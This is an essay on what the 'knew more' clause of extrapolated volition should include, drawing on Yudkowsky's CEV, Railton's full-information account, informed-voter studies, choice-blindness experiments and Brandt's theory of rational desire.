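# What an Extrapolated Volition Should Know: Facts, Self-Knowledge, Experience and Moral Truth in the "Knew More" Clause

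## What "knew more" means and what it could include

An extrapolated volition is what a person would want if they knew more, reasoned better and understood themselves better. People act on one another's extrapolated volitions every day. For example, someone asks a friend for orange juice, and the friend finds only lemonade in the refrigerator and brings that, guessing that the person would have asked for it if they had known what was there. Philosophers have used the idea since the nineteenth century to say what makes a life go well for the person living it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) to say what a very capable AI should do. Both uses depend heavily on what the improved person is assumed to know, which is disputed.

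### The 2004 formula

Yudkowsky distinguishes a person's decision, which is what they actually ask for, from their volition, which is what they would ask for with better information and more thought. A genie that grants wishes to the letter acts only on decisions, and Yudkowsky advises anyone who finds one to lock the bottle away.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this to everybody. The AI predicts what people would want under improved conditions, finds where those wants agree, and acts on the agreement. Yudkowsky describes CEV, in what he calls poetic terms, as what we would wish for if we "knew more, thought faster", were closer to "the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". Four more phrases cover how many people's wishes combine and who has a say in the procedure.

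| Phrase | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Knew more | True beliefs in place of false or missing ones; Yudkowsky's example is Fred, who picks the wrong one of two boxes when he wants the diamond |
| Thought faster | More time and more brainpower for the same problem, enough to notice a simpler route to the same end |
| Were more the people we wished we were | Less weight for desires a person would disown, such as a hatred they are ashamed of |
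| Had grown up farther together | The effects of living and arguing with others, since nobody forms their views in a padded cell |
| Converges rather than diverges | Open options wherever humanity's later views are hard to predict |
| Cohere rather than interfere | More weight for strong and settled wishes, so that a clear preference of 10% of people might counter a weak, muddled one of 60% |
| Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated | A say for each person over which of their own desires count |
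| Interpreted as we wish that interpreted | Room for the procedure to rewrite or replace itself |

Yudkowsky's explanation of "knew more" is short, and its only example is the diamond. A few pages earlier, Yudkowsky asks Fred, a hunter-gatherer from islands where nobody has heard of AI, the harder question of what the code of a safe and friendly AI should look like. To answer it, Fred "needs more than knowledge of simple facts". He would have to learn whole disciplines, acquire new skills, perhaps become smarter, and "answer moral questions he doesn't know how to ask". Yudkowsky does not say whether answering those moral questions counts as knowing more, thinking faster or growing up.

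The later page *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, on the reference site Arbital, expands the clause to "We knew everything the AI knew". It describes extrapolating a single person in three directions: more knowledge of facts and expected outcomes, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge, with some extra self-control. This version therefore lists self-knowledge alongside "knew more", whereas the 2004 phrase is broad enough to include it. Knowing what an outcome would feel like does not clearly belong to any of the three. The page also acknowledges that even a term like "know more" seems "complicated and value-laden".

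### A plan for an AI and a theory of the good

CEV is a proposal about what to do with a machine, while the philosophical theories related to it try to explain what it is for something to be good. On a full-information account, something is good for you if, and because, you would want it (or want yourself to want it) once fully informed. LessWrong has separate pages for CEV as a target for an AI and extrapolated volition as a moral theory. In a post on the site, the pseudonymous crazy88 and a coauthor call CEV an epistemic proposal and the philosophers' theories metaphysical ones. A definition of what is good for people has to give a plausible answer in every case, so one bad case can refute it, whereas a procedure for finding out what is good for them only has to work well enough. This fits Yudkowsky's statement that CEV is there "to ask what solution we want" and that whatever comes out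 of it may replace it.

The separation is less clear than it sounds, because Yudkowsky's version of extrapolated volition is also a moral theory. On that theory, a person who asks "What is right?" is asking what their own decision-making would favor after more knowledge, argument and self-understanding. An objection to full-information accounts therefore bears directly on the theory. As crazy88 and the coauthor grant, it also bears on the AI proposal, to the extent that the AI must extrapolate individuals before looking for agreement among them.

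In a comment on crazy88's post, Yudkowsky describes how the AI might work out what a person would want if they knew more. The AI builds a model that predicts how the person decides, and separates what they ultimately value from what they believe about the world. Then it replaces their beliefs with its own and runs the model again. In the second run, a man who had reached for a glass of bleach, thinking it was water, wants water instead. This method requires separating beliefs from values, and some convictions are hard to classify. "It would be wrong to leave my father on his own" might be a belief that the AI should correct if it is false, or a value that it should leave alone.

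### The ideal adviser

The philosophical version goes back at least to Henry Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics*, which considers the view that a man's good on the whole is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw, and fully felt in imagination, the consequences of every course open to him. The feeling matters because people who drink champagne that is sure to disagree with them have often foreseen the morning after but not "fore-felt" it, as Sidgwick puts it.

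Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) gave the idea the form that most later writers discuss. Railton takes an actual person, A, and imagines an improved version, A+. A+ has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and makes no mistakes in choosing means to ends. He also has full factual information about A's body, psychology, capacities, circumstances and history, including the relevant laws of nature. Something is good for A if it satisfies what A+ would want A to want, supposing A+ were about to find himself in A's condition and circumstances. Railton means good in the non-moral sense, as when sleep or a friend is good for someone.

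His example is Lonnie, who is traveling abroad and feels wretched. Lonnie is homesick, has an upset stomach, and craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. He is also dehydrated, which people often cannot tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would make both his stomach and his dehydration worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and knows that plenty of clear liquid would soon make Lonnie feel better and even ease his homesickness. He also knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find it to drink. Knowing all this, he might well want Lonnie to want the clear liquid. If so, the clear liquid is good for Lonnie, even though Lonnie craves milk.

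The relevant question is what the fully informed adviser would want for the actual person, not what he would want for himself. In an example from crazy88 and the coauthor, someone who wants to see a film would do well to look up the session times. Their fully informed counterpart already knows the times and has no wish to look them up, but would want the actual person to do so.

### Four kinds of knowledge

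Ordinary facts are those a person could look up, measure or learn from an expert, such as what milk does to a dehydrated traveler. Facts about one's own mind include motives, fears and tendencies that the person may never have noticed. Experiential knowledge is knowing what it is like to undergo something, as opposed to knowing descriptions of it. Evaluative facts, if there are any, are facts about what is good, right, worth wanting or supported by reasons, and they include moral facts.

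Suppose Ruth, an engineer in Cork, has been offered a three-year post in Singapore and means to accept. In the first case, the firm is about to close its Singapore office and she doesn't know it. If she learned this ordinary fact, she would turn the offer down without any other change in her.

Now suppose the office is secure, but Ruth is wrong about why she wants to go. She says it is for her career. Her real motive is a quarrel with her sister, and her interest in Singapore would fade within a month of their making up. If she saw that about herself, she might stay and call her sister.

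Or suppose Ruth is right about her motives. She has never lived more than an hour from her family, and she accepts a well-supported forecast that she will be lonely for most of the first year. She still does not know what it is like to be lonely for that long. If she did, she might refuse the post, even though she had already accepted everything in the forecast.

Finally, imagine that Ruth knows all of this and that her father is frail. If she goes, her sister will have to care for him. Ruth knows how many hours that will take, what it will cost and how her sister will feel about it, and she still thinks she is entitled to go. If it is a fact that going would be unfair, learning that fact might lead her to stay, even if she learned nothing new about the contract, her motives or what living abroad feels like. If there is no such fact, she has nothing more to learn here, and two people who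 know everything else about the case could still disagree about it.

The same subject can fall under more than one heading. Ruth's future loneliness, for example, involves a fact about her mind (that she will be lonely), experiential knowledge (what the loneliness is like), and an evaluative question (whether a better career is worth it).

Full-information theorists have usually included facts, self-knowledge and experience but left out moral truth. Sidgwick wanted a forecast that was "emotional as well as intellectual". Railton's A+ has "complete and vivid knowledge" of himself and his surroundings. Kurt Norlin (1995), reviewing *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* by the philosopher Connie Rosati, says such accounts require a person to comprehend, both intellectually and imaginatively, the ways her life might go. None of these descriptions includes knowledge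 of what is good.

### Finding the good or making it

Subjectivism is the view that a person's attitudes make things good for them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, mentions someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it on tasting it. Eating some would plausibly benefit this person, so many subjectivists look to informed desires instead of actual ones. They still hold that the pineapple is good for the person because of the informed desire. A robust realist holds that evaluative facts do not depend on anyone's attitudes, actual or idealized. On this view, if cruelty is bad, it would stay bad even if every fully informed person enjoyed it.

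An idealized attitude tracks value if it detects what is already good independently of the attitude, and constitutes value if it makes the thing good. A good criminal jury tracks whether the defendant committed the crime, which was settled before anyone voted, whereas a film festival jury makes a film the winner by voting for it. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, draws this distinction for welfare economics. Some theorists think satisfying a person's preferences constitutes their welfare, while others treat preferences only as evidence of welfare, reliable so far as people seek their own benefit and judge it well. The two groups could agree about every case and still disagree about why their verdicts are right. The philosopher David Enoch has argued that only the tracking view gives a good reason to improve the adviser's information,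 and Sobel's paper is a reply to that challenge.

Railton is hard to place here. He says clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of the underlying facts about Lonnie and his situation, not because of what Lonnie-Plus wants. He compares this to radioactive decay. An ideally informed physicist might put the probability of some decay event at one fifth, but the physicist's judgment does not explain why the probability is one fifth. So Lonnie-Plus tracks facts, but they include Lonnie's existing tastes and his ability to acquire new ones, and a robust realist would not usually let the good depend on those. Sobel counts Railton among the philosophers who developed or endorsed full-information accounts, while Railton calls his own position moral realism. Both descriptions are fair, as long as the realism is not robust.

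### With evaluative facts or without them

If the adviser knows evaluative facts, a full-information account becomes circular, because it defines what is good for you as what you would want if you knew, among other things, what is good for you. The philosopher Alexander Sarch, whom Fumagalli quotes, says that such theories "become unilluminating" if full information includes the true theory of welfare. Realists can avoid the circle by saying that the evaluative facts hold anyway and the adviser only reports them, but then the adviser's wants play no part in making anything good.

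Programmers face a similar problem. In the comment on crazy88's post, Yudkowsky imagines a philosophy student who advises a chess programmer to have the program make "good moves". The advice is correct, but the programmer can't use it until someone defines winning in terms a computer can check.

If the adviser instead knows everything except evaluative facts, the definition is no longer circular, but it is less clear why anyone should heed the advice. Rosati, whom Fumagalli also quotes, doubts that actual people would recognize their fully informed selves "as authoritative". Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that what fully informed people would want themselves to desire does not match what we intuitively count as part of our well-being. Railton concedes that some people may need rather unappetizing things in order to flourish. He answers that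 such things can be good for a person and still be morally bad. That answer works for a theory of non-moral good but helps less with CEV, where the AI acts on the result. The clause about the people we wish we were might still screen out some of the worst cases.

Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, makes both complaints with one example. David, miserable abroad like Lonnie, does not know that there is a music festival near his apartment, and Zhuang asks whether the idealized David would want him to go. If the answer depends on what David already likes, then his good depends on his present state of mind, which Zhuang thinks a realist cannot accept. If it depends on what David would come to love once idealized, it is unclear why that should matter to the actual David, who feels nothing for music now. And if only the idealized David could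 answer, Zhuang suspects that the account is circular, because what is good for David would be whatever David thinks is good for David.

The last step looks weak, because descriptive facts could settle what David would want even if outsiders cannot work it out. Railton observes that people's desires tend to vary regularly with their beliefs. If the description of A+ determines everything A+ believes, which Railton calls "another big 'if'", it may also determine what A+ wants. The worry about the David who feels nothing for music is harder to answer, because more descriptive information about the other David's pleasures does not obviously give this David a reason to go.

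Sidgwick had already considered both ways of defining a person's good. He observed that the version based on foresight and imagination "does not introduce any judgment of value". But he found it closer to common sense to treat the desire for one's own good as having authority, so he preferred to define that good as what a person would desire if their desires were "in harmony with reason". This second definition includes that authority and, with it, an evaluative notion that the first leaves out.

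## The diamond in the other box: ordinary facts

Fred wants a diamond, and exactly one of the two boxes in front of him contains one. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is for box B. Yudkowsky uses this case to introduce the word "volition", and uses it again a few pages later to explain "knew more".

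Yudkowsky explains in four ways why handing Fred box A would not help him. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it, and happier with B. He would later wish he had picked B. He wanted the box with the diamond, and named A only because he guessed the diamond was there. He would have chosen B if he had known a simple fact.

When box A is empty, all four lead to the same conclusion. But suppose it holds a glass copy so good that Fred will never find out. He won't be disappointed or wish he had chosen differently, yet he wanted a diamond and would have asked for B if he had known. The "knew more" clause goes by what Fred would have chosen with that knowledge, so his choice is a mistake even if nobody ever notices. In a similar example on Arbital, giving vegetarians pepperoni pizza is a poor way to help them, even if pepperoni would taste best to them.

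Arbital also describes the knowledge to be added as "veridical knowledge of declarative facts and expected outcomes". Declarative facts are facts that someone can state, such as where the diamond is. Expected outcomes are what will probably follow from each choice. Neither phrase clearly covers experience or Fred's moral questions.

Facts of this kind seem the least controversial to supply. A friend who knew where the diamond was would tell Fred, and Fred would be grateful. Yudkowsky calls this a short distance, meaning that Fred would readily agree with his extrapolated volition if someone explained it to him.

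A stubborn Fred is harder to help. He refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but he would still be indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition "muddled". It is easy to work out what he would choose if he believed the truth, but harder to say how far that should count against his refusal to hear it. Yudkowsky thinks other humans should accept Fred's refusal once he has heard the argument, because people predict one another badly and are too inclined to interfere in one another's lives.

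### Replacing the beliefs

In Yudkowsky's procedure, the AI separates a person's values from their beliefs, replaces the beliefs with its own, and reruns the decision.

Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* contains a simple model of a decision-maker whose values and beliefs are already separate. Terminal values are things a person wants for their own sake, and instrumental values are things they want because of what those things lead to. The model has a list of possible outcomes, each with a number for how much the decision-maker values it, and a probability for each outcome given each available act. The score of an act is the sum, over all outcomes, of probability times value:

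score(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × V(outcome)

The decision-maker picks the act with the highest score. Supplying facts means replacing the person's probabilities, P, with the AI's and keeping the person's values, V, unchanged.

In the essay's example, someone's sister has pneumonia. Her survival is worth 1 and her death 0. She has a 0.9 chance of surviving with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it, so giving her penicillin has an expected value of 0.9 and withholding it has an expected value of 0.3. A brother who believed that penicillin causes pneumonia would withhold it, although he valued her life just as much. If someone corrected that belief, he would give her the penicillin.

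The same calculation applies to the man who reaches for a glass of bleach. Suppose he is 99.99% sure the glass contains water and assigns the remaining 0.01% to bleach. He values drinking water at +1, drinking bleach at −1000 and not drinking at 0. By his own beliefs, drinking scores 0.9999 × 1 + 0.0001 × (−1000), or about +0.9, so he drinks. The AI knows the glass contains bleach. With its probabilities in place of his, drinking scores −1000 and not drinking still scores 0, so he would not drink.

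The AI would not have to be sure about the bleach. With these values, the man would leave the glass alone if the chance of bleach were above about one in a thousand. A well-founded 1% suspicion would lower the score for drinking to about −9. The clause should therefore include expected outcomes as well as settled facts.

However, the AI first has to get the man's values right, and it can't infer them just from seeing him reach for the glass. Another man might reach for it in the same way because he knows it contains bleach and wants to die. If both men had the AI's beliefs, the thirsty man would put the glass down and the suicidal man would drink. To tell them apart, the AI would need more evidence, such as what each would do if he smelled the glass. (Whether it should then act on the suicidal man's wish is a separate question.) More evidence would probably be enough in this case. The deeper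 worry is that much of what people want may not divide cleanly into values and beliefs.

### Clippy's values and Alfred's puppy

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes Clippy, a robot that tries to make as many paperclips as possible. In one version, its programmers have written "maximize paperclips!" in a particular place in its design, a "utility function slot". They can make Clippy cleverer and better informed, then check the slot to confirm that it still aims at paperclips. Carlsmith assumes that humans have no such slot, and that their beliefs, values and habits of thought form "a jumbled, interconnected mess".

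We can find out what Clippy values by reading the slot, without asking what it would want if it knew more. That question seems necessary for humans, but they have no slot to hold fixed while their beliefs change.

*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* raises a similar doubt about the brain. "We should ban guns" and "We should save lives" feel like the same sort of conviction, even though someone might want a ban only because they think it would save lives. A woman who has wanted a ban for thirty years, at first because of crime, may by now simply hate guns. If bans turned out to raise crime, the AI should reverse her view when it still depends on crime, but perhaps not when she has come to care about a world without guns for its own sake. She may not know which is true of her, and possibly neither is. Yudkowsky thinks well-chosen dilemmas can often reveal where a value came from, but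 he calls the work "cognitive archaeology" and expects mistakes.

Other desires concern things that do not exist. Carlsmith imagines Alfred, who wants his new "puppy", Doggo, to be happy. Alfred takes Doggo to the park to make a puppy happy, but Doggo is really a simple robot without consciousness, made by mischievous aliens. Carlsmith lists eight cases to show how people can be wrong about what to value, and Alfred's is basically the only one that is a straightforward mistake about means.

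Even so, Alfred's case is more complicated than the bleach case. After the AI's beliefs replace his own, the thirsty man still values water, and the model can send him to the tap. Alfred wants Doggo to be happy, but nothing he does can make a robot happy, so under the AI's beliefs every act scores the same on the one thing he cared about. He might get a real dog, if what he valued was a happy animal. He might also keep walking the robot, as a child goes on loving a toy, or lose interest. To choose among these, the AI has to predict how Alfred would change on learning that Doggo is a robot, and replacing his probabilities isn't enough to do that.

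Sometimes part of the desire survives. The Fred of the islands hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. No such beings exist, but in Yudkowsky's telling Fred's wish grows stronger even after he learns this, presumably because he still wants to be free of hatred. Values can also extend to things a person has never heard of. Fred does not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, yet he would not want an AI to cover the solar system in paperclips. The AI has to translate its description of that outcome into terms of what Fred cares about. That is easy here, because everyone he knows would die, but it may be much harder with stranger outcomes.

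### Which facts are relevant?

Philosophers often say that the improved person should have all the relevant facts. No one thinks Alfred needs to know the boiling point of lead, but Carlsmith asks what makes a fact relevant, and the answer is not obvious.

The scoring model suggests that a fact is relevant if it changes the probability of something the person values, given at least one of the acts open to them. By this test, the location of the diamond is relevant to Fred, and the boiling point of lead is not. But applying the test requires already knowing what the person values, so it depends on the same separation of values from beliefs.

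It would be too broad to instead count a fact as relevant whenever learning it would change what the person wants. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to him. He might call the book brainwashing before reading it, but afterwards he would say it gave him a better view of life. We could exclude the novel by counting only the facts that *ought* to affect him, but that requires an evaluative standard, which a clause about ordinary facts was supposed to do without.

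Another option is to supply every fact, relevant or not. Carlsmith thinks that a being with full information would be nothing like a human, and pictures a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This version's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny, mirror-like machines, and it cannot explain the appeal to the original Carlsmith. This fits Yudkowsky's category of a long-distance volition, which the present person finds "blankly incomprehensible". CEV is supposed to give such distant selves much more power to veto something than to demand it. This limits the damage they can do, but does not show that they are right about what the original person values.

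### What better-informed voters would choose

Nobody can yet carry out the full procedure on a human being, but political scientists have attempted something similar for whole electorates. Scott Althaus's *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* describes a body of work that defines people's interests as the preferences they would have if fully informed. Jane Mansbridge's version includes what people would know "if they had a chance to live out the consequences of each choice". The statistical estimates of electorates' informed preferences are less ambitious than her definition.

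In *Uninformed votes* (1996), Larry Bartels used surveys from the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. The surveys recorded how people voted, their social characteristics, and how well informed about politics their interviewers judged them to be. Bartels used a probit model, which estimates the probability of an either-or outcome, here a vote for one of two candidates. He let the effect of each characteristic vary with how informed the person was. Being a retired homeowner in the South, for example, might make a well-informed person more likely to vote Republican but have no such effect on a badly informed one. Bartels then set everyone's information to the maximum, kept their other characteristics the same, and estimated how they would have voted.

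On average, an individual's probability of voting for a given candidate changed by about ten percentage points. Bartels's later essay *The Irrational Electorate* puts people's actual choices about halfway between fully informed voting and tossing a coin. Many of these individual differences canceled out in the national total, but not all. The popular vote differed from the estimated informed result by an average of three points, which is enough to swing a close election. Incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democratic candidates almost two points better.

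Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, applied a similar method to policy questions in American surveys from 1988 and 1992. Althaus found that because some groups know much more about politics than others, surveys often misrepresent what the public would think if everyone were equally well informed. The actual public looked more progressive than the simulated, equally informed public on some issues and more conservative on others.

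These effects are moderate, if information causes them. But the studies did not observe anyone becoming better informed. They used the votes of well-informed people to predict how less informed people of the same age, income, religion and so on would vote if informed. People who follow politics closely may also be more curious, more partisan or more fond of argument, and demographic characteristics do not capture those traits. If those traits explain the difference in votes, the model has estimated what a different sort of person wants. This matters a great deal for extrapolated volition, which is supposed to be what the same person would want.

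People who are well informed about politics can also be wrong about it. Bartels cites a 1988 survey in which most strong Democrats said that inflation had got worse under Reagan, when it had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%. Mistakes like this are often most common among people who do well on factual questions about politics. People may also change their policy views to fit a choice they have already made. The political scientist Gabriel Lenz studied the 2000 campaign, in which privatizing Social Security was a major issue. Voters who learned where the candidates stood on it mostly adopted the position of the one they already supported. By election day, their views on privatization matched their votes so well that the issue appeared to have decided how they voted.

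Bartels also describes work by Richard Lau and David Redlawsk, who found that about 70% of people voted for the candidate who best matched their own preferences. They took each voter's party loyalty, policy positions and opinions of the candidates as given. That avoids replacing the voter's outlook with someone else's, but Bartels objects that those attitudes may contain errors. A voter might favor privatization only because of a false belief about the pension fund. Lau and Redlawsk's method would leave that position unchanged, while Bartels's lets any part of a person's outlook vary with information. Yudkowsky's procedure would correct the belief about the fund and keep whatever the voter ultimately cares about. Neither of the other two methods separates such beliefs from what the voter ultimately cares about.

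### Giving people the facts

Experiments can at least answer the objection that informed people differ to begin with. Researchers choose at random who receives the facts, so the two groups should otherwise be alike on average. In several recent experiments, people learned what they were told but their attitudes barely changed.

Inequality is a well-studied example. *Do People Support Information Campaigns about Inequality?* (Blesse, Lergetporer and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 59 studies, with 185 separate results, on how facts about inequality affect support for redistribution. Support did not change significantly in 63% of the results, rose in 23% and fell in 14%. This gives little reason to think that most people's views on redistribution would change if they knew how unequal their country was, though such a count can mislead because a small study may easily miss a real effect.

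Dertwinkel-Kalt (2025), in *Public Support for Environmental Regulation*, gave property owners information about the costs, requirements and timeline of an environmental regulation. This increased their knowledge of the regulation but had no significant effect on their support for it or their plans to adopt the technology. Their existing environmental preferences predicted their responses much better. Dertwinkel-Kalt concludes that the opposition comes from differences in what people fundamentally want. That may go too far, because the experiment supplied facts only about the regulation. An owner might oppose it because of a factual belief that the experiment didn't address, such as the belief that scientists exaggerate climate change.

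Voting intentions can be just as stable. Macdonald (2026), writing for the University of Toronto, reports on an experiment in which the political scientist Semra Sevi and colleagues used a chatbot to teach people where political parties stood. Participants' understanding improved by about 13 percentage points, especially on issues they cared about, but there was little effect on which party they preferred or how they intended to vote.

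Other experiments have found larger effects. In *Factual knowledge can reduce attitude polarization* (2025), Stagnaro and Amsalem found that people were willing to learn facts for and against their own side. Those who did so moved toward more moderate policy views, and the change was still visible a month later. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) gives its main finding in its title. It also cites recent experiments in which information changed people's policy attitudes, belief in conspiracy theories and preferences between candidates. But whether an election was honest is a question of fact, so the finding about election integrity is closer to Fred changing his mind about the boxes than to someone changing what they want.

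An attitude that survives a correction may be a value that never depended on the mistaken belief, or the person may have accepted the new fact without working out what follows from it. Yudkowsky's procedure runs the whole decision again, so the model of a person could reach a new conclusion where the actual person did not. These experiments also supply far fewer facts than an AI could. For both reasons, the experiments may underestimate how much an extrapolated volition would differ from what people want now.

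Blesse and colleagues' own experiment gives a clearer example of a preference that does not depend on a belief. They surveyed about 3,000 people in Germany and told a randomly chosen third of them that 63% of results show no effect of inequality information on support for redistribution. In the control group, 46% thought that "no effect" was the most common result, compared with 63% of those given the figure. Being given the figure did not significantly change people's support for governments publishing facts about inequality. That support should have fallen if people wanted the facts published only to change minds. When asked why an informed public matters, about 40% of respondents described information as essential to democratic government, participation or forming opinions. For them, learning that information rarely changes minds is no reason to want less of it.

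## The hidden motive: facts about one's own mind

Many of the Germans in the inequality survey said they wanted the facts published for the sake of democracy. Some of them may have been wrong about their own motive. People often misjudge why they want something, and the real reason is one more thing they could know.

Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives a deliberately silly example. A man campaigns to ban green shoes and believes he does it out of goodwill. If he could read a printout of his own emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness toward people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind about the ban.

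*On the limits of idealized values* gives a more ordinary case. Betty feels passionately about a cause, but only because she wants to impress her friend Beatrice and fit in with her peers. If she knew this, she would reject those feelings.

In Yudkowsky's version, a life is at stake. Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts other people and has to be stopped. A look inside Fred's mind shows that he hates Steve and that the rest is rationalization. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to stop hating people altogether. With less hatred in him, he would repudiate the plan and be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve. (Yudkowsky would not kill Steve for Fred in any case, and asks only whether doing so would count as helping Fred.)

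### Does self-knowledge belong to "knew more"?

Fred's hatred of Steve is as much a fact as the diamond's being in box B. Fred could be wrong about either, and a good enough observer could find out the truth. Railton provides a precedent for including such facts under "knew more", since his A+ knows all about A's psychology. But Yudkowsky discusses Steve under "were more the people we wished we were", and Arbital lists self-knowledge, together with some added self-control, as a separate direction of extrapolation.

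One reason to keep it separate is that these facts are about the desire rather than the thing desired. Learning where the diamond is changes what Fred expects to find in each box, but learning that he hates Steve doesn't change what he expects killing Steve to lead to. In the scoring model, the probability of each outcome stays the same, so his decision changes only if the discovery also changes what he values.

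Fred's hatred may have led him to think Steve more dangerous than he is. Learning about it would give Fred a reason to look at the evidence again. But the AI has already replaced Fred's beliefs about Steve with its own, so it doesn't need to know his motives to correct those beliefs. If Steve is harmless, that fact removes Fred's stated reason. The hatred raises a separate problem only if Steve really does hurt people, and even then it may do little to discredit Fred's wish, because someone who felt no hatred might also want Steve stopped.

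Besides informing Fred, Yudkowsky's procedure also works out "the result of diminishing Fred's hatred". If Fred knew that he hated Steve but hated him as much as ever, he might still kill Steve. It therefore makes sense to treat Fred's knowledge of his motive as part of "knew more", and his reduced hatred as a result of his wish to be a better person. The man who wants green shoes banned needs only to know his motive. Yudkowsky suspects that if people routinely modified their own minds, we would see little difference between Fred's regret after losing his hatred and his regret after learning that the diamond was in the other box.

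Self-control is harder to classify as knowledge. Arbital acknowledges that it raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. In another version of the story, Fred sincerely holds that murder is wrong but has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve. Complete self-knowledge would reveal this desire to him, but Yudkowsky does not think satisfying it would help him. A full list of Fred's attitudes, including the hidden ones, does not determine which of them the AI should act on.

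### Reasons people never had

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people have little direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favored the pair on the far right. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that position had influenced them.

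In later experiments on choice blindness, researchers asked people to make a choice, used sleight of hand to switch it for another, and asked them to explain the switched choice. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried this with moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general moral principles, and the others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the law should forbid large-scale government surveillance of e-mail meant to fight crime and terrorism.

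The questionnaire was on a clipboard, with some of the statements on a slip of paper glued lightly over the first page. When participants folded that page behind the board, the slip stuck to the back of the board, exposing statements with the opposite meaning. Their ratings stayed in place, so someone who had strongly agreed that the law should forbid surveillance now seemed to have strongly agreed that it should permit it.

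The researchers asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which now meant the opposite. Participants noticed about half of the reversals, counting those they mentioned only after the researchers explained the trick. Overall, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. Independent raters judged the explanations without knowing the original answers, and by their ratings 53% of participants argued unequivocally against their own earlier view at least once. Participants were more likely to notice a reversal when their original answer was strong, but they still missed almost a third of the reversals of answers at the ends of the scale. Those who said they had strong moral convictions in general were no more likely to notice than anyone else.

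Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020), in *Depolarizing American voters*, tried something similar in New York six weeks before the 2016 presidential election. Their final sample was 122 people, 89% of whom planned to vote for Hillary Clinton. Participants compared Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 leadership traits by marking a line between their pictures. The experimenters secretly moved many of the marks toward the middle for 69 of the participants. These 69 corrected only 12% of the altered answers they discussed, and 94% of them justified an overall score that made them look less partisan than they were. One man had placed "experienced" 94% of the way toward Clinton. When he saw the mark at 59%, he explained that both candidates were experienced in their own fields. The trick did not change participants' views of how competent each candidate was. In an online version with 498 people, Clinton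 and Trump supporters accepted the altered answers at nearly the same rate.

More recent work suggests that people notice more than they admit. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, asked 64 people to choose between pairs of photographs or faces on a computer. In some trials, the computer then showed the rejected picture as if it were the chosen one. Pupils widened in these trials whether or not participants mentioned the switch, and participants often failed to report switches they had noticed. The researchers conclude that people in such experiments often know what they chose but are reluctant to speak up.

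This makes the low detection rates less convincing. But choosing a photograph is not much like taking a moral position, and wider pupils don't prove that someone knew what was wrong. Some comparisons also rest on very few people, because only 11 participants in the first experiment had usable data for switches they never reported.

Even if many participants noticed, the experiments show that a fluent explanation is poor evidence of a motive. The reasons people gave for supporting surveillance cannot be the reasons they opposed it a few minutes earlier. An AI could not learn people's motives just by asking. It also could not show them a printout of their emotions and treat their agreement as confirmation, since many of the New Yorkers accepted a false report of their own open-mindedness and found reasons for it. The man who wants green shoes banned might accept a false report of bitterness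 just as readily.

### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

If the AI has found the real motive, a test that the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) might settle whether the desire should still count. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt wanted to replace talk of what is good with talk of what people rationally desire, and to define rational desire using only facts, logic and psychology.

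Brandt called his test cognitive psychotherapy, though it is not the clinical treatment of that name. A person confronts a desire with the relevant information by "repeatedly representing it", as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Brandt allowed only reflection on available information. He excluded rewards, punishments, the influence of a prestigious person, artificially induced relaxation and evaluative language, because any of these might bring in outside values. He called a desire irrational if it would not survive this process and rational otherwise, meaning only that it is not irrational to have it. The test also covers aversions, and it is meant for things that people want or avoid for their own sake.

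Brandt thought the information has to be repeated because people acquire many likes and dislikes by association and lose them in much the same way. Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* describes three methods of unlearning a desire: pairing the thing we like with something unpleasant, no longer pairing it with whatever made it pleasant, and repeatedly reminding ourselves how it differs from similar things. The third matters most to Brandt's argument. For example, if a woman has feared all dogs since one bit her in childhood, hearing once that most dogs don't bite will probably not help. In Brandt's procedure, she would call this fact to mind vividly and often, especially when a dog was near, and would notice how that dog differed from the one that bit her.

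Her fear generalizes from an untypical example, which is one of four mistaken origins Brandt lists. Desires can also come from false beliefs. In Piper's example, someone wants to become a stockbroker because his parents want him to be financially secure, and then discovers that they care more about his happiness. Advertising and culture can make people desire or dislike things they have never experienced, such as a low-prestige job that is actually quite satisfying. Severe deprivation early in life can also leave a lasting drive, as when someone who grew up poor keeps accumulating money.

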